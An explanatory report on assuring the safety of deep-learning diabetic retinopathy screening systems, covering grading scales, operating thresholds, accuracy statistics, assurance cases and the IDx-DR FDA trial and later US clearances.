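# Safety assurance for deep-learning screening of diabetic retinopathy before clinical use

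## What the screening system does and what must be shown about it

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, caused by diabetes. Without treatment it can cause blindness. Treatment works best before symptoms appear, so many countries invite people with diabetes to have their eyes photographed regularly, and trained readers (graders) check the photographs for early signs. In 2018 US regulators authorised the first system that reads the photographs without a clinician, and other image classifiers have since come into use in clinics and screening programmes.

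A classifier of this kind is a neural network trained on photographs that experts had already graded. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so they can't be checked line by line, but regulators and health services can check how often it goes wrong and on which patients. A patient whose disease is missed may lose their sight. False alarms lead to unnecessary hospital visits, and enough of them lengthen the queue for people who need treatment.

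### The disease and the screening visit

The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an external review of the evidence, describes retinopathy as developing in three stages. In background retinopathy, tiny bulges (microaneurysms) form in the vessel walls and may leak a little blood. In pre-proliferative retinopathy, the changes are more widespread and the bleeding is heavier. By the proliferative stage, so many vessels have failed that parts of the retina run short of blood, and the eye grows new vessels in response. These new vessels are fragile, and they bleed and scar, which can lead to retinal detachment.

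Maculopathy is diabetic retinopathy that affects the macula, the small central area of the retina used for fine vision. Fluid leaking from nearby blood vessels makes the macula swell (macular oedema), which blurs central vision. A patient can have maculopathy while the rest of the retina shows only background changes.

Early disease has no symptoms because small leaks away from the macula leave reading and face recognition intact. Even new vessels can go unnoticed until one bleeds. In the UK in 2017, 33.8% of people with diabetes aged 12 and over had some retinopathy, and 12.3% had a form that threatened their sight. *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) reports that sight loss from retinopathy has fallen since UK screening began in 2003, particularly among people of working age. Better diabetes care over the same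 years probably accounts for part of the fall.

At a standard English visit, staff widen the pupils with drops and take two 45-degree colour photographs of each eye, one centred on the macula and the other on the optic disc, where the optic nerve enters the eye. Scotland takes one photograph per eye and uses drops only when small pupils spoil the picture. Human graders in England then grade each eye, and the worse eye determines what happens next. People with no retinopathy return in a year, or in two years after two clear results in a row. Those with milder referable disease return for surveillance every three to six months. Those with active proliferative disease or higher-risk maculopathy are referred to a hospital eye service. If the photographs are too poor to grade, a clinician examines the eye directly with a slit lamp, a kind of microscope.

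Just over a million people in England were screened for diabetic retinopathy in 2020/21, and each visit produced at least four photographs. This volume explains the interest in automation. A classifier can read the photographs first and pass suspicious cases to people, or it can give an immediate result in a clinic that has no grader. In both roles it is one part of a screening system that also includes the camera, the software around the network, the operator's instructions and the way the result is presented.

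### Three grading scales

Whether a system "misses disease" depends on how severe the disease must be to count. Three grading scales recur in the evidence. The ETDRS levels are named after the Early Treatment Diabetic Retinopathy Study, a large US trial that began around 1980. They run from 10 to 85 in order of severity, but the size of the gaps between the numbers has no meaning. Reading centres still use these levels in research. In 2003 an international group of specialists condensed them into a five-step scale that doctors could apply in an ordinary clinic. England has its own scale, with an R grade for retinopathy and an M grade for the macula.

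| What the grader sees | ETDRS level | International scale | English grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| No retinopathy | 10 | None | R0 |
| Microaneurysms only | 20 | Mild | R1 |
| A few haemorrhages or fatty deposits as well | 35 | Moderate | R1 |
| More extensive haemorrhages or early changes in the small vessels | 43–47 | Moderate | R2 (roughly) |
| Widespread haemorrhages or marked vessel changes | 53 | Severe | R2 |
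| New vessels, or bleeding from them | 61 and above | Proliferative | R3 |
| Signs of disease at the macula | Separate grading | Separate grading | M1 |
| Usual referral line | 35 or higher, or macular oedema (US device trials) | Moderate or worse, or macular oedema | R2, R3 or M1 |

The match between rows is approximate, especially around R1 and R2, where the English scale is based on particular features and has no exact ETDRS equivalent. The third row shows the practical difference. Someone with a few haemorrhages well away from the macula has "more than mild retinopathy", the US cut-off, and counts as a positive case in a US trial, but in England is graded R1M0 and screened again in a year. A classifier with a US cut-off will therefore seem to refer too many people in England, even when it classifies every photograph as its makers intended.

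Studies also differ in how they detect swelling of the macula. A flat photograph cannot show swelling directly, so graders infer it from signs such as fatty deposits near the centre. Some studies instead check with optical coherence tomography, a scan that measures the thickness of the retina. The review for the UK National Screening Committee groups English referable disease with more than mild retinopathy, which is reasonable for a broad survey, but it means that sensitivities of 90% from two studies may describe different sets of patients.

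### From photograph to score to decision

The network receives each photograph as a list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each pixel. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, describe the learning task in general terms. Developers start with pairs $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, where $x_i$ is an image and $y_i$ is the label a person gave it. They assume an unknown function $f$ links the two and search for a function $h$ that approximates it. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the network's internal weights, often millions of them, to reduce that distance.

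In a typical retinal network, early layers respond to edges and spots, and later layers combine these into patterns that tend to accompany disease. The last layer gives a score, say between 0 and 1. Software then combines the scores from several photographs into one result for the patient, usually by taking the worse eye's score.

Someone must choose an operating threshold, the score above which the system calls a result positive. Lowering it catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the two against each other for every possible threshold, and developers like to publish it because it describes the network as a whole. A clinic uses only one threshold, though, and Macdonald and colleagues argue that the accuracy at that threshold should inform the decision to adopt the system.

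A study at a German diabetes centre, included in the UK review, illustrates how much the choice of threshold matters. Researchers ran one product, RetCAD, at three thresholds on photographs of 1,618 patients, of whom 267 had more than mild retinopathy on an ophthalmologist's examination.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed, of 267 | False alarms, of 1,351 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's setting | 70% | 94% | 79 | 83 |
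| Statistically adjusted | 87% | 83% | 35 | 234 |
| Customised for referral | 94% | 69% | 17 | 418 |

The network and the patients are the same in every row. The threshold in the middle row maximises sensitivity plus specificity. This rule makes one missed case count as much as about five false alarms, because about five times as many of these patients were free of the disease as had it. The weighting does not depend on how much harm each mistake does to a patient. The researchers also tuned the threshold on these patients instead of fixing it in advance, so it will probably do a little worse on new ones.

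### What the accuracy figures mean for 10,000 people

Sensitivity is the share of people with referable disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the system clears. Studies measure both against a reference standard, a grading assumed to be correct, so mistakes in that grading affect both measures.

Suppose 10,000 people with diabetes attend screening and 12% have referable disease, close to the UK figure for sight-threatening retinopathy. The system has a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 90%.

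| | Referable disease | No referable disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System positive | 1,044 | 880 | 1,924 |
| System negative | 156 | 7,920 | 8,076 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

The system misses 156 people and raises 880 false alarms. The positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, is 1,044 out of 1,924, or 54%. The negative predictive value, the share of negative results that are correct, is 7,920 out of 8,076, or 98%.

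That 98% is less impressive than it sounds. A system that cleared everybody without looking would have a negative predictive value of 88% here, simply because 88% of the people are free of referable disease. Predictive values move with prevalence, the share of people who have the disease:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{prevalence})}$$

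In a clinic where only 5% of patients have referable disease, the same system's positive predictive value drops to 31%. Predictive values from one programme therefore do not apply to another with a different prevalence.

Raising the sensitivity to 95% would reduce the number of missed cases from 156 to 60, with no more false alarms if specificity stayed at 90%. But with a fixed network, the usual way to raise sensitivity is to lower the threshold, which reduces specificity. If specificity fell to 80%, false alarms would double to 1,760, so the service would find 96 more people with disease but make 880 more unnecessary referrals. Whether that is a good trade depends on who handles the positives. A second human reading of the photographs takes a few minutes. A hospital appointment takes much longer, and the extra appointments can lengthen waiting lists and delay treatment.

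The 156 also face different risks. Someone with early maculopathy whom the system wrongly clears may come to no harm before the next screening visit a year or two later, but someone with active proliferative disease may bleed into the eye in that time. Calling a healthy eye R1 does little harm, while calling an R2, R3 or M1 eye healthy can do a great deal. Macdonald and colleagues therefore want studies to publish the full cross-table of true grade against system result, with confidence intervals.

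A confidence interval describes how far chance in the choice of patients could have moved a figure. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of their 95% intervals would contain the true value. For a sensitivity $p$ in a study with $n$ diseased patients, the interval is roughly

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 1,200 diseased patients, a measured sensitivity of 87% has a confidence interval from about 85% to 89%. With 100, the interval runs from about 80% to 94%, which is too wide to reliably distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. The relevant sample size is the number of patients with disease, which may be little more than a hundred in a study of 1,000. In a Californian study in the UK review, one system flagged 21 of 22 patients with more than mild retinopathy, a sensitivity of 95.5%. One more miss would have lowered it to 91%. The interval accounts only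 for chance in which patients were sampled, not for a poor reference standard or for differences between the study's patients and the clinic's.

### Photographs that give no result

Cataracts, small pupils and patient movement can make photographs unreadable to both people and networks. Researchers can count these ungradable results in three ways, and the choice can change the reported sensitivity by many percentage points.

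In this hypothetical case, 1,000 of the same 10,000 people get no result, and 180 of those 1,000 have referable disease. The system still performs at 87% and 90% among the other 9,000.

| Ungradable results | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 87% | 90% |
| Counted as positive | 89% | 82% |
| Counted as negative | 74% | 91% |

When the system rejects a patient's photographs, counting that patient as positive suits a programme that sends all such patients for an examination, because none of them is wrongly told they are clear of disease. But it also credits the network with detecting disease in photographs it did not read, so a system that rejected every photograph would have a sensitivity of 100%. Leaving these patients out measures only how well the system reads the photographs it accepts. Counting them as negative gives the worst case for sensitivity, which is realistic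 where patients without a result tend not to attend the follow-up.

Published studies differ in how they treat photographs that the system cannot grade. A large London comparison of eight systems counted them as positive, along with those showing disease. A Danish study left them out. At the German centre, another product, IDx-DR, reached a sensitivity of 90% on 1,145 patients, but it could not analyse the photographs of a further 438, more than a quarter of those who might otherwise have had a result. The 90% is correct for the patients whose photographs it could analyse, but a service that planned its clinics around that figure alone would not allow for the patients left without a result.

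### The assurance case

An accuracy figure can be interpreted only alongside the referral line, threshold, patient group and rule for ungradable photographs behind it. Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power record such conditions with their conclusions in an assurance case, called a safety case when the conclusion concerns safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a defined use.

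Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the core of a safety case as three parts: claims, which are true or false statements about the system; evidence, which establishes facts; and arguments, which connect the two. A top claim breaks down into smaller ones until each rests on something a reviewer can inspect. Odu, Belle and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Instantiation of Assurance Cases from Patterns Using Large Language Models*, add the elements that matter most for a medical device: the context in which a claim holds and the assumptions that the argument deliberately leaves unproved. The documents can be very long, and Odu and colleagues cite an estimate of more than 500 pages for an air traffic control system.

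For a retinal system, the top claim might be that it misses no more referable disease than the graders it replaces. The defined use could be screening adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, using two photographs per eye from one named camera, with a human reading every positive or ungradable result. The evidence would include an accuracy study at clinics that supplied none of the training photographs. The assumptions would include that the clinic keeps the same camera and that people with a positive result attend their appointment. If the clinic changes cameras, the study's results remain true but no longer support the claim. Paterson and colleagues give the general rule that the arguments hold only where their stated context holds.

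*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), from the University of York, shows how to build such a case for a machine-learning component. It divides the work into six stages and gives a template argument for each. It is intended mainly for networks that learn once from labelled examples and then stay fixed, as most retinal classifiers do.

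In Stage 1, scoping, developers write down what the whole screening system must achieve and which of those requirements the classifier must meet. The classifier's requirements depend on the screening pathway around it. Where people check every positive result, they can correct false alarms, but a patient whom the classifier wrongly clears usually goes home, so sensitivity matters more than specificity. At this stage, the requirements are written without machine-learning terms.

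In Stage 2, the developer turns the safety requirement into numerical targets for performance and robustness, which is the ability to cope with images that differ somewhat from the training set. English quality standards can supply a minimum, since they trigger a warning when sensitivity for referable disease falls below 85% or specificity below 80%. The system in the worked example would meet both thresholds and still miss 156 people, so the developer would do well to add a stricter limit for proliferative disease and to require the system to meet its targets for each ethnic group and each approved camera.

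Stage 3 covers the data. Hawkins and colleagues ask whether the photographs match the intended setting, cover its variety, have a sensible balance of patients and carry accurate labels. To illustrate poor balance, they cite a kidney-injury model whose developers drew 93.6% of their data from men. On labels, they cite a study in which an unchanged network made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists settled their disagreements by discussion instead of majority vote. Part of a measured error rate can therefore come from the reference standard.

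The training stage, stage 4, should produce a log of decisions that includes the threshold and the reason for it. The York guidance gives the example of a retinal system that sorts patients into four levels of urgency. A single accuracy figure would not show that the system labelled urgent cases as routine 13 times, or that one of the eight specialists in the comparison did so 20 times.

In stage 5, verification, people independent of the developers look for failures by testing the network on photographs the developers have never seen. Good test sets contain difficult combinations, such as an elderly patient with a cataract, small pupils and a smear on the lens. Mathematical proof can give limited help. Hawkins and colleagues point out that users learn little about the effect of real disturbances, such as rain, from a proof that tiny changes to every pixel leave the network's answer unchanged.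 For a fundus camera, the equivalent disturbances would be blur or poor lighting.

In Stage 6, deployment, the team installs the system, tests it in real clinical pathways, and then monitors its inputs, its outputs and the assumptions of the case. One of the guidance's examples is a six-month hospital trial in which the system advises and clinicians decide. This protects patients, but it measures doctor and system together, and doctors may rely on the advice. A shadow deployment, in which the system runs alongside normal care without affecting it, avoids that problem but doesn't show how staff will behave once the results affect care.

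AMLAS covers only the machine-learning component and takes the safety requirements for the wider system as given. If a health service has set the tolerable number of missed cases too high, every AMLAS stage can succeed and patients will still be worse off. Evidence also tends to be weakest for the deployment stage. *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems* (Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues, 2022) presents a detailed safety case for an artificial pancreas, a device that doses insulin automatically. It argues the development half in full but leaves the deployment half undeveloped.

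### Approval and adoption

Two bodies may properly reach different conclusions from this evidence. A device regulator decides whether the product is safe and performs as its manufacturer states, for the use the manufacturer defines, and its approval allows the product to be sold. Bagheri and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration has issued guidance suggesting that manufacturers submit assurance cases with their applications.

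A health service has to decide, separately from the regulator, whether to put the product into its own pathway, where the alternative is usually a working system of human graders. It needs to know how the product would affect the graders' workload and hospital referrals, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Several retinal systems have European or US approval, but at the time of the March 2026 review the UK National Screening Committee did not recommend automated grading in the UK programmes, although Scotland has used an older automated system since 2011. The reviewers judged that some but not all products had met the committee's accuracy criteria. They found no eligible UK study of cost-effectiveness, and no study of any kind that measured whether patients kept more of their sight.

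## The first US authorisation: IDx-DR in 2018

On 11 April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised the screening system IDx-DR for use without a clinician reading the retinal photographs. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, report the trial behind the decision and call IDx-DR the first autonomous diagnostic AI that the FDA had authorised in any field of medicine. Michael Abràmoff founded IDx, which makes the system and paid for the trial.

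The FDA authorised IDx-DR through its De Novo pathway, which is for low- to moderate-risk devices with no equivalent already on the market. De Novo authorisation lets the applicant sell its product and creates a new type of device, with rules that later makers of similar products must follow. The FDA explained its reasoning in decision summary DEN180001, which is reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*.

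The authorisation covers only adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, photographed with one camera, the Topcon NW400. An operator in a primary care clinic takes two photographs of each eye and sends them to the company's server. The server returns one of three results: more than mild retinopathy (ETDRS level 35 or higher, or macular oedema) detected, not detected, or insufficient image quality. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and those with a negative result should return later for another test. If image quality is insufficient, the clinic should retest the patient at once or refer them.

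IDx-DR combines several algorithms rather than using a single network to turn a photograph straight into a score. One algorithm checks image quality. Separate detectors then look for microaneurysms, haemorrhages and fatty deposits, and a further algorithm combines their outputs into a result. The company trained the detectors on more than a million small patches of retinal images. It fixed the software and its operating threshold before the trial, so the system doesn't learn from the patients it screens.

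### The risks and the rules

The FDA identified three risks and matched each to measures meant to reduce it.

| Risk | Measures |
|---|---|
| A false positive leads to unnecessary procedures | Clinical testing; software testing and hazard analysis; a protocol for technical changes |
| A false negative delays examination or treatment | The same measures, plus labelling |
| The operator supplies photographs of inadequate quality | Labelling; training; human-factors testing, which checks whether people can use the device properly |

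These measures became the "special controls" in section 886.1100 of the federal device regulations. The government's online edition, the eCFR, still listed the same six controls in August 2026.

| Special control | What the manufacturer must do | What IDx supplied |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Software documentation | Describe the algorithm fully; state how camera hardware affects performance and set minimum specifications; manage cybersecurity; limit the harm from failed components and operator mistakes | A hazard analysis, test reports and a minimum image size of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels |
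| 2. Clinical data | Measure sensitivity, specificity and predictive values under expected conditions of use; give confidence intervals; justify any assumption that several samples from one patient are independent; measure variation between users and cameras | A trial with 900 participants and a repeatability study with 24 |
| 3. Training | Teach operators to take and process good photographs | A four-hour course |
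| 4. Human-factors testing | Test how the training affects operators' performance | Preliminary tests, then the success rate of new operators in the trial |
| 5. Change protocol | Define how large a technical change must be before it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness | A protocol under which such changes require a new FDA submission |
| 6. Labelling | Explain how to take good photographs and what the output means; warn that the device screens only for its stated disease, does not treat it and cannot replace follow-up care; summarise the clinical results and the patients tested | Instructions, warnings and a summary of the trial |

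None of the six controls sets a minimum sensitivity. IDx agreed its targets with the FDA for this trial, and another manufacturer could in principle agree different ones. The controls also do not require manufacturers to report accuracy separately by sex or ethnic group, or to keep measuring it after the product goes on sale.

They also do not call for evidence that patients keep more of their sight. *With an eye to AI and autonomous diagnosis* (Keane and Topol, 2018), an editorial published with the trial, recalled the history of software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. The FDA approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of screening mammograms in Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people. A large study later found that it did not improve diagnostic accuracy.

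### How the trial worked

Ten primary care clinics enrolled 900 adults between January and July 2017. People with persistent blurred vision, floaters or past laser treatment to the retina could not take part, so the results apply to patients without symptoms. An outside contractor held the locked software, and the company could not access it until the data were final.

Each clinic chose operators from its existing staff, none of whom had photographed an eye before. They took the four-hour course and had no further training during the trial. If the software rejected a patient's photographs three times, the operator widened the pupils with drops and tried up to three more times.

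At the same visit, a certified photographer used a different camera to take four pairs of wide-field stereo photographs of each eye, and also took an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan of the macula. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, which had long graded retinopathy for large clinical trials, read the photographs and settled disagreements by majority vote. The photographers and readers did not know the IDx-DR results.

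The reference standard was demanding because the wide-field photographs covered more than twice the area that IDx-DR received, and the stereo pairs could show swelling directly. An almost identical version of the software had reached a sensitivity of 97% in a laboratory study, where the experts graded the same flat photographs as the software. Abràmoff and colleagues think the harder standard and the poorer photographs that new operators take partly explain the lower sensitivity in the clinics.

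The early recruits probably included too few people with referable disease to measure sensitivity well. As the protocol allowed, the statistician therefore directed recruitment partway through the trial towards people with high blood sugar, mainly those with an HbA1c above 9%. HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. This enrichment supplied 319 of the 819 participants in the final analysis, including 101 of the 198 with disease. Prevalence was 32% in this group and 19% among the other 500.

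The higher prevalence raised the trial's positive predictive value to 73% (173 of 238 positive results). With the same sensitivity and specificity, it would be about 67% among the ordinary recruits.

Enrichment can also distort sensitivity and specificity. People with poorly controlled diabetes may have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, and those without referable disease may still have more microaneurysms, which could trigger false alarms. To correct specificity for this, the statisticians used a regression model to estimate it among ordinary recruits. The estimate was 90.7%, compared with the observed 89.5%.

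They planned no such correction for sensitivity. The FDA's summary calls 87.2% the sensitivity "corrected for enrichment", but the methods in the trial article show that the figure was adjusted only for small sample size. In a model this simple, that adjustment adds half a person to those found and half to those missed, giving 173.5 out of 199, or 87.2%. Sensitivity among ordinary recruits could therefore be somewhat lower, and the article does not report it separately for the 97 of them who had disease.

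### What the system found and missed

| Group, by the reading centre's grading | Correct results | Share (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 173 of 198 flagged | 87.4% (81.9–92.9%) |
| Macular oedema visible on stereo photographs | 28 of 29 flagged | 96.6% (82.2–99.9%) |
| Oedema at the centre of the macula on OCT | 16 of 19 flagged | 84.2% (60.4–96.6%) |
| No more than mild retinopathy | 556 of 621 cleared | 89.5% (86.9–93.1%) |

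The system also flagged every participant at ETDRS level 43 or higher, including all 16 with proliferative disease. It missed 25 people with more than mild retinopathy. Only one of them had oedema visible on the photographs, so the other 24 must have been at level 35, the lowest level that counts as more than mild. English graders often call this level R1.

So the misses were concentrated among cases where a miss does the least immediate harm. But 16 proliferative cases is a small sample, and a system that missed one in five such cases would still have about a 3% chance of finding all 16. Keane and Topol likewise concluded that the trial could not establish how well the system detects the most severe disease.

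OCT showed central macular oedema in 19 people, but the expert readers had identified only six of them from the stereo photographs. IDx-DR flagged 10 of the remaining 13, perhaps because of other signs of retinopathy in the same eyes. The three it missed had swelling near the part of the retina used for reading. When the researchers added the OCT cases to the definition of disease, estimated sensitivity fell slightly, to 85.9%.

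Missing one case in eight is worse than the laboratory results but may still be better than some existing care. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly found 33%, 34% and 73% of cases on the same grading scale. Those studies had different patients, so the results are not directly comparable.

### What the 85% threshold meant

The observed sensitivity exceeded 85%, which the trial article calls a "superiority endpoint" and the FDA's summary calls a performance threshold. The 95% confidence interval extends down to about 82%, so the trial did not show that the true sensitivity was above 85%.

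The statistical test used a lower number. For sensitivity $p$, its hypotheses were

$$H_0: p < 0.75 \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_A: p \geq 0.75$$

To succeed, the trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75%, with at most a 2.5% chance of doing so wrongly. This meant the lower end of the confidence interval had to be above 75%, and it was. The trial also met the corresponding limit for specificity, which was 77.5%.

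The 85% came from planning the size of the trial. The researchers wanted at least an 85% chance of success if the true sensitivity was 85%, and calculated that they would need 149 participants with disease. For specificity, they assumed a true value of 82.5% and calculated that they would need 682 participants without disease. They ended up with 198 participants with disease and 621 without.

The observed sensitivity of 87.4% (173 of 198) is weak evidence that IDx-DR's true sensitivity exceeds 85%. If the true sensitivity were exactly 85%, about one in five trials of this size would still produce 173 or more correct results by chance. A trial would need roughly 1,900 people with disease to show convincingly that a system with a true sensitivity of 87.4% exceeds 85%. In patients like those analysed, IDx-DR's sensitivity is probably between 82% and 92%, and very probably above 75%.

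### Patients without a result

Of the 900 people enrolled, 892 completed all the procedures and 819 of them entered the main analysis. The other 73 lacked either a grade from the reading centre or a result from IDx-DR. The FDA at one point counts 38 people whose photographs IDx-DR rejected as inadequate and 35 without a reading-centre grade, while the trial article gives 33 and 40. Both report that 10 of the people whose photographs were rejected had more than mild retinopathy, so the difference does not affect the sensitivities below.

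| How to count the unanalysed participants | Found | With disease | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them all out | 173 | 198 | 87% |
| Count the 10 as referred | 183 | 208 | 88% |
| Count the 10 as missed | 173 | 208 | 83% |
| Worst case for people without a reading-centre grade | 173 | 214 | 81% |
| That worst case, with the 10 also missed | 173 | 224 | 77% |

Counting the 10 as referred is consistent with the label, but it assumes that they then see a specialist. *Factors associated with loss to follow-up after point-of-care diabetic retinopathy examination*, a study of a US programme that reads eye photographs remotely, found that only 32.3% of examinations needing follow-up led to an eye-care visit within six months. At that rate, about three of the 10 would be examined, and the figure would be 85%.

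The worst case, which both accounts give as 80.7%, concerns different people. According to the trial article, the researchers assumed that the system was wrong about everyone the reading centre could not grade. This is equivalent to 16 more missed cases. That is very pessimistic, because only 4% of graded participants with a negative result had disease. At that rate, the expected number of additional missed cases would be less than one.

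Keane and Topol noted that the worst case falls below 85%, although the article mentions only that it still rules out 75%. Also counting the 10 rejected patients as missed lowers the estimate to 77%, with an interval that includes 75%. This combination of assumptions is unlikely to be true, but it shows that the trial's statistical success depended partly on how the researchers handled a few dozen people.

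Nearly half of those people had cloudy lenses or lenses that could not be graded, compared with about a tenth of the analysed group. From the article's counts, 13% of Black participants had no usable comparison, compared with 6% of white participants.

Both accounts report no significant difference in race between the analysed and unanalysed groups. That may be correct for a single test across all nine racial categories, several of which contained only a few people. But the accuracy figures leave out a larger share of Black participants than of other participants, and a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. This does not prove that IDx-DR rejects Black patients' photographs more often, because the reading centre may have been responsible for more than half of the failures.

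### Operators and repeated photographs

IDx wanted newly trained operators to obtain four usable photographs from at least 80% of patients, and they did so for 96%. Among patients who eventually got a result, 65% needed only one attempt, and 76% had succeeded by the third. The remaining 24% got a result only after eye drops, so a clinic that did not use drops would have missed the 80% target.

Each operator had also photographed 10 people before the trial began. The trial had no comparison group with shorter training or none, so it shows that people can do the job after this course, but not how much the course contributed.

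A separate study tested whether IDx-DR gives the same result when the same person is screened repeatedly. Twenty-four people from the trial, half of them with disease, each went through the full procedure 10 times. Three operators took turns on two NW400 cameras. The system rejected five of the 240 sets of photographs, all five from one person. For 23 of the 24 people, the accepted sets all gave the same result. The other person had nine negative results and one positive.

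The FDA describes this as 99.6% agreement, which is 234 out of 235. Ten visits by the same person provide little evidence of how the system will behave with someone else, so the number of people, 24, is the more informative sample size. One of the 24 had an inconsistent result, and the 95% interval for that share runs from nearly zero to 21%. Patients whose scores lie close to the operating threshold are the most likely to get inconsistent results, and a group this small may include very few of them. Both cameras were the same model, so the study did not test the effect of changing to another kind of camera.

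### Differences between groups of patients

The researchers found no significant effect of age, sex, race, ethnicity, blood sugar, lens condition or clinic on sensitivity. This is weak reassurance because only 198 participants had the disease. If disease was equally common in all racial groups, about 56 of them were Black. If the system detected 80% of cases in Black patients and 90% in everyone else, a trial of this size would find that difference less than half the time. The analysis included 12 Asian participants, perhaps three of whom had disease, so the trial had almost no chance of detecting a difference in sensitivity for that group.

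The only significant result was higher specificity in people over 65 ($p = 0.030$). Abràmoff and colleagues suggest this is because younger retinas have a shiny surface layer that can resemble fatty deposits. This is plausible, but they tested seven characteristics against both sensitivity and specificity, and 14 tests will fairly often produce one such result by chance.

They also argue that detectors trained to find haemorrhages should carry less risk of ethnic bias than a network that can use any pattern in the image, because a haemorrhage is a sign of retinopathy in a patient of any ethnicity. This is a reason to expect similar performance across ethnic groups, but the detectors still have to find haemorrhages in photographs whose colour and clarity vary between patients. Whether they do so equally well in each group can only be established by testing larger numbers of patients.

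### Does repeat screening limit the harm?

The FDA accepted that false negatives were the main risk. It reasoned that retinopathy usually progresses slowly, so later screening would offer more chances to find a missed case. Patients should also see an eye specialist every year for other conditions, and those visits would catch some missed cases. Both safeguards work only if patients are examined again before the disease does harm and that examination detects it.

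When the FDA announced the authorisation, Malvina Eydelman, the official in charge of its eye-device division, said that about half of patients with diabetes do not see their eye doctor every year, as UPI (2018) reported. Poor attendance was the main reason for putting the system in primary care. It also means that a yearly specialist visit cannot be relied on to catch what the system misses.

Easier testing seems to increase the share of patients who get tested. Huang, Channa and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for diabetic eye disease increases access and health equity*, compared Johns Hopkins clinics in the US with and without IDx-DR. The share of patients tested within the year rose from 46.1% in 2019 to 54.5% in 2021 at clinics with the system and stayed at about 40% at the others. Nearly half the patients at clinics with the system therefore still went untested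 in 2021. After adjustment for differences between the patients, the gain was 7.6 percentage points larger where the system was in use. However, the clinics were not chosen at random, and the pandemic began between the two years. The study also counted everyone with diabetes, so it does not show how many people return after a negative result.

The repeatability study is another problem for the FDA's argument, because a system that gives the same answer on 10 sets of photographs will also tend to repeat its mistakes. If the retina has not changed by the next visit, the system will probably miss the disease again, and may detect it only after the damage has grown.

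Some evidence on second rounds of screening comes from Thailand, with a different classifier. Limwattanayingyong, Nganthavee and colleagues (2020), in *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program*, used photographs of 5,738 patients screened twice, two years apart, and simulated the referral of those whose disease the classifier had found. Sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 95% in the first round and 90% in the second. The simulated referrals had removed the obvious cases, and the remaining and new cases were harder to see.

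In the same study, 25% of patients who had moderate retinopathy without macular oedema in the first round had sight-threatening disease two years later. Most of the people IDx-DR missed were at the mildest end of that range, so their risk may have been lower. A year's delay would not harm most of them, but the FDA's argument is much weaker for someone who does not return for several years.

Missed follow-up after a positive result may matter even more. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a review of six studies, includes a US programme that used IDx-DR alongside human graders. In that programme, 99 of 279 patients (35.5%) attended follow-up within three months, against 12% in the comparison group.

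At these rates, if 10,000 new patients had the 19% prevalence of the trial's ordinary recruits, IDx-DR would miss about 245 people with disease and correctly flag about 1,700. If the flagged patients attended at the rate in that programme, about 1,100 of them would still not have seen a specialist after three months, more than four times the number IDx-DR missed.

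## Later US clearances: new cameras and new software versions

IDx-DR's authorisation in 2018 gave later companies an easier way into the US market because they could compare their devices with it, whereas IDx-DR had no earlier device to be compared with. Under the 510(k) route, named after a section of the federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a company asks the FDA to find its device "substantially equivalent" to one already authorised, called the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. Their technology may differ if the differences raise no new questions of safety or effectiveness and the company's data support the comparison.

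Companies also use the 510(k) route when changes to their own products are large enough to need a new clearance, with the previous version as the predicate. The main clearances up to July 2026 relied on very different amounts of new evidence.

| Date | Product or change | Camera | New evidence on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | EyeArt | Two Canon models | A clinical trial |
| June 2021 | IDx-DR, new interface | Topcon NW400 | None |
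| June 2022 | IDx-DR v2.3, new image-quality check | Topcon NW400 | A re-run on stored photographs of 850 people |
| November 2022 | AEYE-DS | Topcon NW400 | A trial with 531 people |
| June 2023 | EyeArt v2.2.0 | Adds the Topcon NW400 | A trial with 171 people analysed, and a re-run on the eyes of 655 |
| April 2024 | AEYE-DS | Adds the hand-held Optomed Aurora | Two studies, with 317 and 362 people |
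| July 2026 | iPredict-DR | iCare DRSPlus | A trial with 871 people analysed |

Each clearance names its cameras because the evidence comes from photographs taken with those models. Another camera may change an image's colour or sharpness enough to move a patient's score across the operating threshold. Even a newer model from the same manufacturer can need its own clearance. AEYE-DS was already cleared for the Topcon NW400, but its maker was seeking a further clearance for the NW500. With the NW500, the system reached a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 90%, according to Eyewire's *AEYE Health Partners With Topcon Healthcare Announce Results of Autonomous DR Screening*.

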